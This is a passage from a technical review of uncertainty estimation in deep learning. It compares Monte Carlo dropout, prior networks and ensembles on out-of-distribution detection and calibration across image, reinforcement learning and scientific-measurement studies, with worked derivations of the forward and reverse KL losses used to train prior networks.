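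The prior network had two advantages over the other models, its Dirichlet output and its OOD training images. On CIFAR-10, the training images probably mattered more. Using the prior network's largest class probability to detect SVHN images scored 98.1, only 0.4 points below differential entropy, and any softmax classifier provides that probability. An ordinary classifier trained to give equal class probabilities on CIFAR-100 images might have done as well. Malinin and Gales discuss earlier work that trains classifiers this way, but they do not include one as a baseline in their image experiments.

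A test on noisy digits showed what the prior network's Dirichlet adds. The familiar data was MNIST and the OOD data was Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from many alphabets. Without noise, every method scored at least 98.8 using predictive entropy. The networks were then trained and tested on MNIST with added Gaussian noise, which had a standard deviation of 3 on pixel values that ranged from −1 to 1. Many digits should be hard to read at this noise level, so predictive entropy should be high on the familiar data too. Dropout's score using predictive entropy fell to 58.4, the same as the plain network's, and its score using mutual information fell to 79.1. The prior network still scored 99.8 using differential entropy.

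This is the strongest result for prior networks in the paper, but the prior network's mutual information, which should also measure distributional uncertainty, scored only 22.3. This is far below chance, so familiar digits usually had higher mutual information than Omniglot characters. The concentration parameters for noisy digits may have fallen below 1, where the two measures move in opposite directions, as with Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1). That would explain both scores. If so, differential entropy separated the datasets even though the network hadn't learned the intended sharp peak for ambiguous inputs. It is also unclear from the paper whether the Omniglot images received the same noise. If they didn't, the noise alone could have distinguished the two datasets.

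Malinin and Gales also used uncertainty to detect the networks' mistakes on in-distribution images. On CIFAR-10 the three models had almost equal AUROC: 92.4 for the plain network, 92.5 for dropout and 92.2 for the prior network. The prior network had a higher area under the precision–recall curve, at 52.7, compared with 48.7 for the plain network and 48.4 for dropout. This measure depends on the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and it tends to rise with the error rate. The prior network's slightly higher error rate (8.5% against 8.0%) may therefore account for a small part of its lead.

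### An independent comparison in 2020

In *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020) tested both methods on WideResNets, residual networks with unusually wide layers. They trained networks on each of four datasets and tested each network on three others, giving twelve pairings. The LSUN images they used were all of bedrooms. An asterisk marks the dataset whose training images served as OOD examples for the prior network. The scores are AUROC in percent, computed from predictive entropy.

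| Training set | OOD test set | Plain | Dropout | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100* | 86.27 | 89.92 | 85.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.72 | 96.25 | 98.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 88.83 | 92.04 | 83.30 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 93.19 | 94.33 | 99.10 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10* | 94.58 | 94.97 | 99.60 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 92.97 | 93.31 | 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | CIFAR-100 | 91.20 | 93.75 | 99.50 |
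| FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10* | 94.59 | 96.06 | 99.60 |
| FashionMNIST | LSUN | 93.34 | 97.40 | 99.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.25 | 80.70 | 85.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN* | 81.52 | 85.59 | 92.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 77.22 | 76.58 | 86.38 |

The prior network improved on the plain network by a mean of 6.48%, or 5.6 percentage points, and dropout improved on it by 2.76%, or 2.4 percentage points. Dropout beat the plain network in eleven of the twelve pairings, a better result than in 2018, and the prior network beat it in ten.

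The prior network scored below the plain network twice, both times when trained on CIFAR-10. It scored 85.60 against 86.27 on CIFAR-100, and 83.30 against 88.83 on bedrooms. The CIFAR-100 result is surprising because the prior network had been trained to be uncertain on images from that dataset. Averaged over the three OOD sets, the plain network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 88.3, the dropout network 92.7 and the prior network 89.3.

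The prior network also classified familiar images less accurately. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 88.10%, compared with 95.06% for the plain network and 96.22% with dropout, so it made more than twice as many errors as either. It was also less accurate on SVHN and FashionMNIST, but slightly more accurate than both on CIFAR-100. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the poor detection, because the SVHN prior network detected all three OOD datasets almost perfectly even though its accuracy was only 90.10%, compared with 96.67% for the plain network.

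Mitros and colleagues noticed that their CIFAR-10 prior network did worse than the original and blamed overlap between the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Malinin and Gales had written that the two datasets share no classes, but some are at least closely related. CIFAR-100 has foxes and bears, for example, and CIFAR-10 has dogs and cats. Overlap can do harm because the network is then trained to output a sharp Dirichlet for one image and a flat one for a similar-looking image.

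But both studies used the same two datasets, so overlap cannot explain why predictive entropy scored 95.7 in one and 85.60 in the other. Overlap also doesn't easily explain the network's lower score on bedrooms. Its entropy on CIFAR-10 was low enough to separate those images from house numbers with a score of 98.90, so the lower score means that bedrooms generally received lower entropy than house numbers did. Training on CIFAR-100 apparently made the network's uncertainty high on street digits but not on many indoor scenes.

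Mitros and colleagues also found prior networks "quite unstable and extremely sensitive to hyper-parameter choice", which fits the discrepancy better. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the target precision. The 2018 prior network had reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an older architecture, so the 2020 network probably had poor settings. Mitros and colleagues did not report how its scores changed with those settings, so the comparison shows that a prior network can perform poorly even when competent researchers train it, but not how often this happens.

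Their choice of measure may also have disadvantaged the prior network. They observed that predictive entropy and mutual information were sensitive to class overlap, while differential entropy depended more on the target precision. With differential entropy, the prior network's mean gain over the plain network rose to 9.23%. This figure is hard to interpret because an ordinary classifier has no meaningful precision for computing the baseline.

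Mitros and colleagues preferred SWAG when they considered detection and accuracy together. SWAG samples weights from a Gaussian fitted during training. It had a mean gain of 6.60% and needed no out-of-distribution images.

### Calibration on familiar and corrupted images

A network that ranks unfamiliar images well can still be overconfident or underconfident on familiar ones. In *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, Mitros and Mac Namee (2019) measured the expected calibration error of three architectures on familiar test images, with and without MC dropout. Each cell gives the error in percentage points, first without dropout and then with it.

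| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.77 → 4.23 | 3.08 → 1.55 | 3.29 → 1.55 |
| PreResNet164 | 3.10 → 3.38 | 2.38 → 1.61 | 2.16 → 2.01 |
| WideResNet | 2.00 → 2.55 | 2.10 → 1.47 | 2.12 → 2.08 |

Dropout reduced the error in seven of nine cases. It helped most with VGG16, which had the largest errors without it. On CIFAR-10 it slightly increased the error of the two residual networks, although it raised the accuracy of both by more than a percentage point. The study gives one value per case with no spread over training runs, so differences as small as 2.12 against 2.08 mean little.

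Mitros and Mac Namee then tested unfamiliar classes by training on five classes of each dataset and withholding the other five until testing. This is a near-OOD test, because the withheld images come from the same collection and share its style, resolution and subject matter. They compared the predictive entropy distributions for the two sets of classes using a symmetric KL divergence, which is higher when the distributions differ more. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the divergence from 2.18 to 2.93 for the WideResNet but lowered it from 4.24 to 2.88 for the PreResNet164. Across all nine cases, dropout raised it in four and lowered it in five.

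Mitros and Mac Namee concluded that Bayesian methods were better overall at identifying unfamiliar inputs, though they said the result was not clear-cut. Their results for dropout alone don't support even this qualified conclusion. Lower calibration error was not accompanied by better separation either. Dropout improved the PreResNet164's calibration on SVHN, but the model's divergence between familiar and withheld digits fell from 3.38 to 2.71.

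Corrupted images of familiar classes allow a stricter test because researchers can increase the corruption gradually. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) applied 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of intensity, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Using a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, it compared plain networks, MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on uncorrupted validation images.

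At the mildest corruption level, the methods had similar, low calibration errors. As corruption increased, accuracy fell and calibration worsened for every method. Temperature scaling's error rose sharply because its temperature is fitted on clean images and then stays fixed, but it still did better than a plain network. Dropout tended to do better than temperature scaling, and ensembles were best at the higher corruption levels.

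The ensemble's lead probably doesn't come from having more trained weights than a single dropout network. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, which improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium or high corruption. They also varied the size of the ensemble and found that five networks gave most of the benefit, with small gains up to 50. The lead more likely comes from separately trained networks making different mistakes on corrupted images, which lowers the confidence of their average prediction. Dropout passes share one set of trained weights, as in the regression experiments, so their predictions can't differ as much.

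In an introductory experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST and gave it images of letters. Most of the methods made confident predictions on the letters, even with tuned settings. On rotated and shifted digits, every method except the plain network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so it penalises both poor calibration and uninformative predictions.

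Temperature scaling gave the CIFAR-10 networks the highest entropy of all the methods on SVHN house numbers, but it was poorly calibrated under strong corruption. Dividing the logits by a large constant also raises the entropy of familiar images, so high entropy on OOD images is not enough to detect them. A method can do well on one measure (OOD entropy, ranking OOD images above familiar ones, or calibration) and badly on the other two.

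Ovadia and colleagues did not test prior networks, and the two comparisons that included them reported accuracy and AUROC but not calibration error. A prior network's high AUROC scores do not show how its confidence changes as images deteriorate.

### Where the methods rank in recent comparisons

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) tests dropout, ensembles and a Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, and warns that AUROC depends on both the quality of an uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test data. The same methods can rank differently on near and far OOD images, or on natural and artificial ones.

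*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, May 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Ray trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested twelve methods on three kinds of OOD input. The near set was 50 CIFAR-100 classes, chosen to exclude any that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 class, the far set was SVHN, and the third set was Gaussian noise. The table gives AUROC in percent for four of the methods and dropout's rank among the twelve.

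| Method | CIFAR-100 subset | SVHN | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 82.7 | 85.9 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
| MC dropout | 83.9 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 87.3 |
| Ensemble of five | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 84.9 | 85.0 | 99.1 | 89.7 |
| Dropout's rank | 7th | 4th | 8th | 7th |

Dropout came seventh on average, just ahead of the plain network. It was almost level with the ensemble on house numbers but about four points behind it on the near set, and it detected noise less well than the plain network. Nearest-neighbour distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, came second overall, largely because it detected noise well. When the average includes only the two sets of real photographs, dropout ranks fourth.

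Even this ranking may be unreliable. The plain network reached only 87.1% accuracy, against 93.0% with dropout and 95.3% for the ensemble. Averaging five networks rarely adds eight points, so the plain network's training probably stopped too early. The nearest-neighbour method and three other detectors used this weak network, and they might well have ranked above dropout with a better one. Apart from the ensemble, the baselines used a single random seed. Ray's own method ranked first, and it had used a separate part of SVHN to learn what OOD images look like.

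Ray applied dropout only before the last layer, with a rate of 0.5 and 20 passes, and scored images by mutual information. Dropout in earlier layers might have made the passes more varied, but an older study suggests that the difference would be small. *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) compared several methods, including dropout, on the last layer and on the whole network, and found limited value in making more than the last layer uncertain. However, it mainly tested whether a network could improve its accuracy by declining to answer uncertain cases, not whether it could detect unfamiliar images.

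Ray reported an expected calibration error of 3.5 percentage points for dropout on familiar images, the second highest of the seven methods for which Ray reported it. The plain network had 2.2, the ensemble 2.1 and temperature scaling 1.5. Dropout ranked OOD images slightly better than the plain network did on average, but its confidence on familiar images was less accurate. Temperature scaling reduced the plain network's calibration error by a third but changed the average AUROC by less than 0.2 points.

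The next table lists the results from Malinin and Gales (2018), Mitros and colleagues (2020) and Ray (2026) for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The 2018 and 2020 scores use predictive entropy. The 2026 scores use maximum softmax probability for the plain network and mutual information for dropout.

| OOD set | Year | Plain | Dropout | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near: CIFAR-100 | 2018 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 95.7 |
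| Near: CIFAR-100 | 2020 | 86.3 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
| Near: 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 2026 | 82.7 | 83.9 | not tested |
| Far: SVHN | 2018 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.2 |
| Far: SVHN | 2020 | 89.7 | 96.3 | 98.9 |
| Far: SVHN | 2026 | 85.9 | 87.5 | not tested |

Scores from different years are not comparable because the architectures, training and measures differ, but each row compares methods within one study. Dropout usually does slightly better than the plain network, by an amount that depends on the network and its training. Its advantage ranges from −0.2 to 6.5 points on SVHN and from 0.3 to 3.6 on CIFAR-100. The prior network detected SVHN well in both studies that tested it, but its results on CIFAR-100 differ by ten points.

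Dropout remains a standard baseline. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey from July 2026, lists it as one of five main families of methods. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier findings that deep ensembles significantly outperform dropout on OOD examples. Ray's near-OOD results agree with this, but the SVHN results hardly do, since the two methods performed almost equally there.

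Prior networks are less prominent. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats them, along with evidential networks, as adjacent work. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) present a software library for training and benchmarking uncertainty methods and compare its contents with those of five others. The methods they list include dropout but not prior networks. A method missing from such libraries is harder to include in new benchmarks. Ray's ranking therefore doesn't show how a well-tuned prior network would compare with current detectors, and the 2020 study remains more informative on that method, despite the unexplained failure on CIFAR-10.

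## Monte Carlo dropout in reinforcement learning and scientific measurement

Image benchmarks test a network once, after training, on datasets that researchers have sorted into familiar and unfamiliar. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The agent's training data changes as it improves, so its uncertainty estimates have to be useful while it is still learning. In scientific measurement, the output is often a number with an interval around it, and researchers can check how often the interval contains the true value.

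### An agent in a mirrored gridworld

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a grid 12 cells wide and 4 high, with a vertical set of walls between the two halves. In training, the agent started each episode at a random position in the left half and had to reach a random target in the right half. The agent lost 1 point for each move, except the move that reached the target, which earned 100 points and ended the episode. The OOD test used a mirrored version that the agents had never trained on, with the agent starting on the right and the target on the left.

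The network's input was three grids marking the positions of the agent, the target and the walls. The walls stayed in place, and the agent had already entered the right half in successful training episodes, so the main novelty was a target in the left half.

The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a network predicts the value of each action (the total reward that should follow from it) and the agent takes the action with the highest value. This is a regression problem. Sedlmeier and colleagues compared four networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units:

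- MC dropout, with a dropout rate of 5% before every layer of weights and ten passes per state.
- Concrete Dropout, which learns a rate for each layer.
- A bootstrap network with ten output heads on shared hidden layers. Each head trained on a random fifth of the data.
- The same bootstrap network with the output of a fixed random network added to the heads. Osband and colleagues proposed this addition.

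They saved copies of each network over 10,000 training episodes and averaged the uncertainty of the chosen actions over 30 evaluation runs. Uncertainty should fall in the training environment as the agent collects data and remain higher in the mirrored environment.

| Network | Uncertainty in the training environment | Uncertainty in the mirrored environment |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | No consistent fall | Higher in some episodes, especially early ones, but the order later reversed |
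| Concrete Dropout | No consistent fall, with some increases | Not consistently higher |
| Bootstrap | Fell | Higher throughout |
| Bootstrap with random network | Fell | Higher throughout, by a wider margin |

The paper plots these results as curves on a logarithmic scale and gives no numerical values or AUROC. Sedlmeier and colleagues conclude that a threshold on the bootstrap uncertainty could reliably detect the mirrored states. That is plausible, but the curves are averages, and the uncertainties of individual states from the two environments could still overlap.

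They had expected ordinary dropout to do badly, because Osband had argued that its spread need not shrink with more data, and Concrete Dropout to do better, because its rates can adapt. Concrete Dropout may not have done better because the predicted values grow during training. Without discounting, a target eight moves away is worth 93 points to an agent that takes the shortest path, but nothing would lead a network that has just started training to predict a value near that. In Verdoja and Kyrki's linear model, dropout's variance is proportional to the square of the output, so an increase in output from 10 to 93 would multiply the variance by 86. Lowering the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.08 would divide the factor $p(1-p)$ by only 3.4.

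Dropout also acted on the inputs. If a single input marked the target's position, ordinary dropout had a 5% chance of hiding the target on each pass and a 40% chance of hiding it on at least one of the ten passes. This would add variance in both environments, no matter how familiar the state was.

The experiment used one small environment and one fixed dropout rate. Sedlmeier and colleagues left open whether the problem is general to dropout in sequential decisions or specific to their environment.

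### Soil spectra beyond the training range

Monte Carlo dropout did better than bootstrapping in a 2022 soil study by Padarian and colleagues. They trained convolutional networks to predict the organic carbon content of European soils from visible and near-infrared spectra. The training samples were mineral soils with less than 20% carbon, and the out-of-distribution samples were organic soils with more than 20%. For bootstrapping, they trained on 100 random resamples of the data.

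*Using Monte Carlo conformal prediction to evaluate the uncertainty of deep-learning* (Huang, Padarian and colleagues, 2025) compares Monte Carlo dropout with bootstrapping. Both methods gave reasonable intervals on mineral soils, but on organic soils dropout's intervals widened significantly compared with bootstrapping's. A method meant to flag unfamiliar samples should behave this way.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) cite the study as evidence that dropout's intervals are wider and more reliable on such samples. The claim about reliability needs qualifying, because Huang and colleagues report that both methods were overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true value less than 80% of the time. They don't give separate coverage figures for mineral and organic soils, which would show whether dropout's intervals widened enough.

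An uncertainty interval can widen substantially and still be much too narrow. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and a method's 90% intervals are correct on familiar samples. If the errors on unfamiliar samples are four times as large but the intervals are only twice as wide, the intervals will contain the true value 59% of the time.

Measurement noise can also cause low coverage, even on familiar inputs, because the spread of the passes measures only model uncertainty. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the model uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5, a 90% interval that represents the model uncertainty perfectly will contain only 54% of new measurements. Low coverage therefore shows that the passes alone do not give a usable prediction interval, but their estimate of model uncertainty may still be correct.

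Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty in their own experiment, which predicted clay content from the mid-infrared spectra of 39,177 American soil samples. They used the 5th and 95th percentiles of 100 dropout passes as the bounds of a 90% interval, but the interval contained the measured value in only 74% of cases. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would have to be about 46% wider to contain 90% of the measured values.

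Two other spectroscopy studies report low coverage. *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation for Soil Organic Carbon from Raman Spectra* found that dropout and another approximate Bayesian method fell short of their intended coverage by 22 to 50% before correction, and attributed most of the uncertainty in its predictions to the data. *Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup* (2026) used 200 dropout passes to put error bars on a property of detector pulses. On validation pulses, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should at every stated level. Both studies report these results on familiar kinds of data, so they don't show how dropout responds to OOD inputs.

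### Galaxies, gas clouds and landmines

Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) used OOD data in a study of galaxy shapes. They trained a 34-layer residual network on 18,382 images from nine classes, such as round galaxies, rings and spirals with two arms. The OOD set contained about 15,000 images from four other classes, including merging and irregular galaxies.

They compared an ordinary classifier, a classifier trained with a loss called IsoMaxPlus, and the IsoMaxPlus classifier with 50 dropout passes. IsoMaxPlus learns a reference point for each class and computes class probabilities from an image's distance to these points. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the IsoMaxPlus classifier rejected nearly 90% more OOD images than the ordinary classifier.

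The study never applied dropout to the ordinary classifier, so only comparing the last two configurations shows dropout's effect. The paper describes dropout as preserving the separation between familiar and OOD images that IsoMaxPlus had already produced. For that comparison, the study scored images by predictive entropy and distance to the nearest reference point. Neither score isolates the disagreement between passes, which is the part of the uncertainty that dropout adds.

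Prakash and colleagues also conclude that dropout further improved calibration, but their results don't support this. The expected calibration error on familiar classes was 0.95 percentage points for the ordinary classifier, 0.26 for IsoMaxPlus and 0.33 for IsoMaxPlus with dropout. The increase with dropout is small and may be due to chance. Accuracy was 98.4% with and without dropout.

Jennings, Bellinger and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology*, trained a network on simulated images of 126 galaxies and their surrounding gas. The network uses the brightness of the gas in each pixel to predict the gas's speed and direction across the sky, which astronomers cannot measure directly. On 28 held-out galaxies from the same simulation, the standard deviation across Monte Carlo dropout passes was much smaller than the actual errors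 and had no significant correlation with them, so it did not help to predict where the network was wrong.

Jennings and colleagues attribute this to data uncertainty, because an image from one direction is compatible with many patterns of motion. That would explain why the errors are so much larger than the spread, even if dropout measures model uncertainty correctly. However, the spread was higher for brighter pixels, while the errors tended to be lower there. An astronomer who kept only the pixels with the lowest spread would therefore tend to keep the fainter ones, where the predictions are worse.

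They suggest that the spread is higher for bright pixels because these are rarer in the training data. Bright pixels also produce larger inputs to the network, and larger activations could increase the spread even if bright pixels were common. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

In an appendix, Jennings and colleagues tested the network on clearly OOD inputs, including random noise and ordinary photographs. It predicted gas flows in all of them, including an upward flow in a photograph of a waterfall. They report no dropout spread for these inputs, so the test doesn't show whether dropout would have flagged them as OOD.

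Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, tested dropout on altered images, but they too used no images of unfamiliar objects. They adapted a 50-layer residual network to classify grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, using 5,208 simulated training images. They applied dropout only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.1, and made 100 passes per image. The network classified every clean test image correctly.

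They then made adversarial copies of one grenade image, with changes too small for a person to notice but chosen to mislead the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) uses many small steps. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much each pixel can change.

| Image | Prediction | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean grenade | Correct | 0.222 |
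| FGSM, $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 | Projectile | 0.278 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 | Projectile | 0.434 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 | Projectile | 0.555 |
| PGD, $\varepsilon$ = 0.02 | Landmine | 2.454 |
| PGD, $\varepsilon$ = 0.03 | Landmine | 5.614 |
| Noisy training image | Correct | 0.839 |

Uncertainty was higher for every altered copy than for the original. But the noisy training image, which the network classified correctly, had higher uncertainty than all three FGSM copies, which it misclassified. Any threshold that flagged one of those errors would also flag the noisy image. Lekhak and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and results from copies of a single image can't establish an error rate for demining.

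The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so uncertainty values as high as 5.614 probably come from the logits. With dropout only before the last layer, the variance of a logit has the same form as in a regression network with one hidden layer, so doubling all the features that enter the last layer quadruples that variance. The PGD copies may therefore have high uncertainty because the attack produced large features, and an unfamiliar object that produced small features would have low uncertainty.

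### When the spread rises on unfamiliar inputs

The size of outputs and activations may also explain why dropout responded to organic soils but not reliably to the mirrored gridworld. Organic soils contain more carbon than any training sample. A network that extrapolates in roughly the right direction will give them larger predictions, and dropout's spread tends to grow with the prediction. In the gridworld, the agent had learned to reach its targets by late in training, so familiar states had high values. The network had never learned the value of a target on the left, so it may well have predicted lower values there, with a smaller spread.

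This explanation is a hypothesis, since neither study compares the spread with the size of the predictions. Reversing the soil experiment would test it. If networks trained on organic soils gave wider intervals on mineral soils, that would mean dropout responds to unfamiliarity, whereas narrower intervals would make output size the more likely cause. The existing clay data from Huang and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations, because their OOD samples, with more than 40% clay, also lie above the training range.

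The two experiments also used different standards. The gridworld test required higher uncertainty on OOD states at every stage of training, but dropout produced it only in some episodes. A test of one saved network could therefore have passed or failed depending on when in training the researchers saved it. The soil study compared intervals from finished networks, so it does not show whether the difference held throughout training.

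The quality of the alternative method, bootstrapping, cannot explain the results by itself either. Bootstrapping with 100 resamples responded less than dropout to organic soils, but with only ten heads on shared layers it detected the mirrored states in the gridworld. The resamples of mineral soils all lacked examples above 20% carbon, so the networks trained on them may extrapolate in similar ways. The gridworld heads evidently disagreed more about targets on the left, and adding a fixed random network increased the difference between the two environments.

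## How a prior network's training targets shape its uncertainty

The designers of a prior network choose a target Dirichlet for every training example, familiar or OOD, and so specify how uncertain the network should be on each one. Wrong uncertainty can therefore come from the targets, the way the loss combines them, or the choice of OOD examples. Dropout training, by contrast, does not specify how much the passes should disagree on an unfamiliar input.

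### The 2018 loss

In 2018, Malinin and Gales trained their network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \hat\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha(x))\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha(x))\big],$$

where $\alpha(x)$ is the network's output. The first term averages over the ordinary training set and the second over the OOD examples. Each KL divergence is zero only when the network's Dirichlet equals the target. It has a closed formula, so training needs no sampling.

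The OOD target $\tilde\alpha$ is flat, with every concentration parameter equal to 1. The in-distribution target $\hat\alpha$ is a mean multiplied by a precision. Malinin and Gales fixed the target precision before training, at 1,000 for MNIST and SVHN and 100 for CIFAR-10. The mean is the smoothed label, which gives the right class $1-(K-1)\varepsilon$ and each of the other $K-1$ classes a small $\varepsilon$. Without smoothing, the wrong classes would have parameters of zero, which a Dirichlet does not allow. With ten classes, a precision of 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the target is 91 for the right class and 1 for each of the others.

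Whoever trains a prior network sets the same target precision for every image in a training set, whether the set contains five similar images or five thousand, so the target doesn't measure how much evidence the network has.

According to *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), the OOD examples usually come from a different real dataset. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Malinin and Gales also added the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, on the in-distribution images.

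### Two equally likely classes

Suppose a two-class training set contains many nearly identical images, half with label 1 and half with label 2. With a target of 101 for the labelled class and 1 for the other, half the images have the target Dir(101, 1) and half have Dir(1, 101). The network cannot distinguish these images, so it must output one Dirichlet for all of them. This Dirichlet should have a sharp peak at the centre, because the input is familiar but ambiguous.

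To find the output that minimises the loss, drop the terms that don't depend on $\alpha$. The average loss over the two targets is then

$$\ln\Gamma(\alpha_1) + \ln\Gamma(\alpha_2) - \ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_{c}(\alpha_c - 1)\,m_c ,$$

where $m_c$ is the average of $\ln\mu_c$ over both targets. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\psi(\alpha_c) - \psi(\alpha_0) = m_c .$$

The left side is the average of $\ln\mu_c$ under the network's Dirichlet. The best output therefore matches the average log probabilities of the targets, which is called moment matching.

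Under Dir(101, 1), the average of $\ln\mu_1$ is $\psi(101)-\psi(102) = -0.01$, and the average of $\ln\mu_2$ is $\psi(1)-\psi(102) = -5.20$. Under Dir(1, 101) the two values swap, so averaging over both targets gives $m_1 = m_2 = -2.60$. By symmetry, both parameters equal some $a$ that satisfies $\psi(a)-\psi(2a) = -2.60$, which gives $a = 0.21$.

A sharp peak at the centre would give average log probabilities of about $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. To reach −2.60, the Dirichlet must put most of its density near the corners, where one probability is close to zero. The table compares three possible outputs for the ambiguous images, with losses in nats averaged over the two targets. The reverse loss swaps the two distributions inside the KL divergence.

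| Output | Precision | Mutual information | Differential entropy | 2018 loss | Reverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 | 0.457 | −1.92 | 1.7 | 258 |
| Dir(1, 1), flat | 2 | 0.193 | 0 | 3.6 | 95 |
| Dir(51, 51) | 102 | 0.005 | −1.59 | 193 | 67 |

The 2018 loss is more than a hundred times higher for the desired peak than for Dir(0.21, 0.21). This loss uses the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises an output with little density where a target has a lot. Each target has its density at one corner, and a single Dirichlet can have high density at both corners only if its parameters are below 1.

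The network is then less certain about a familiar, ambiguous input than about one for which it outputs the flat OOD target, if uncertainty is measured by precision or mutual information. Differential entropy gives the correct order, since it is −1.92 for the ambiguous input and 0 for the flat target. This is probably why differential entropy worked on the noisy digits in 2018 and mutual information failed, since that network used the forward loss without cross-entropy.

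### Reversing the divergence

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, traced the problem to the direction of the divergence and proposed swapping its arguments. If $p_c$ is the proportion of class $c$ among the labels at an input, $\beta^{(c)}$ the target for that class and $q$ the network's Dirichlet, the average loss becomes

$$\sum_c p_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\big] = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\ln q(\mu) - \sum_c p_c \ln \mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \beta^{(c)})\Big].$$

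This expression averages the logarithms of the target densities instead of the densities themselves. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is $\sum_k(\beta_k - 1)\ln\mu_k$, which is linear in the parameters, so averaging the logarithms averages the parameters. The loss is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\bar\beta)\big] + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar\beta = \sum_c p_c\,\beta^{(c)} ,$$

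and its minimum is at $q = \mathrm{Dir}(\bar\beta)$. In the example, both parameters are $(101+1)/2 = 51$. The output is Dir(51, 51), with the same precision of 102 as the target for a clear image.

The reverse loss also has the advantage of already containing a classification loss, so a separate one isn't needed. According to an approximation in the paper's appendix, with a target of $\beta+1$ for the correct class and 1 for each of the others, the reverse loss is roughly $\beta$ times the ordinary cross-entropy, plus terms that drive the precision towards $\beta + K$.

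Malinin and Gales trained one network with the forward loss and another with the reverse loss on an artificial problem with three overlapping clusters, using points from a thin shell around the data as OOD examples. With the forward loss, mutual information was higher along the decision boundaries than outside the data. With the reverse loss, it was low throughout the data and high outside.

They then trained VGG-16 networks from five random starts, without auxiliary losses. The table gives classification error in percent.

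| Training set | Plain network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | no result | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.7 | no result | 40.3 | 36.9 |

On CIFAR-10, training with the reverse loss gave half the error of training with the forward loss. Class overlap in the data probably does not fully explain this difference, because few CIFAR-10 images are truly ambiguous. But early in training, a network cannot yet distinguish cats from dogs, so the forward loss would push its Dirichlets towards the corners of the simplex for all cat and dog images.

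The gains in OOD detection on CIFAR-10 were smaller. AUROC based on mutual information rose from 91.6 to 95.7 on LSUN and from 92.4 to 95.7 on TinyImageNet. On SVHN it rose from 97.8 to 98.2, which is within the variation between random starts. The ensemble scored 93.2 on LSUN, 90.3 on TinyImageNet and 89.5 on SVHN.

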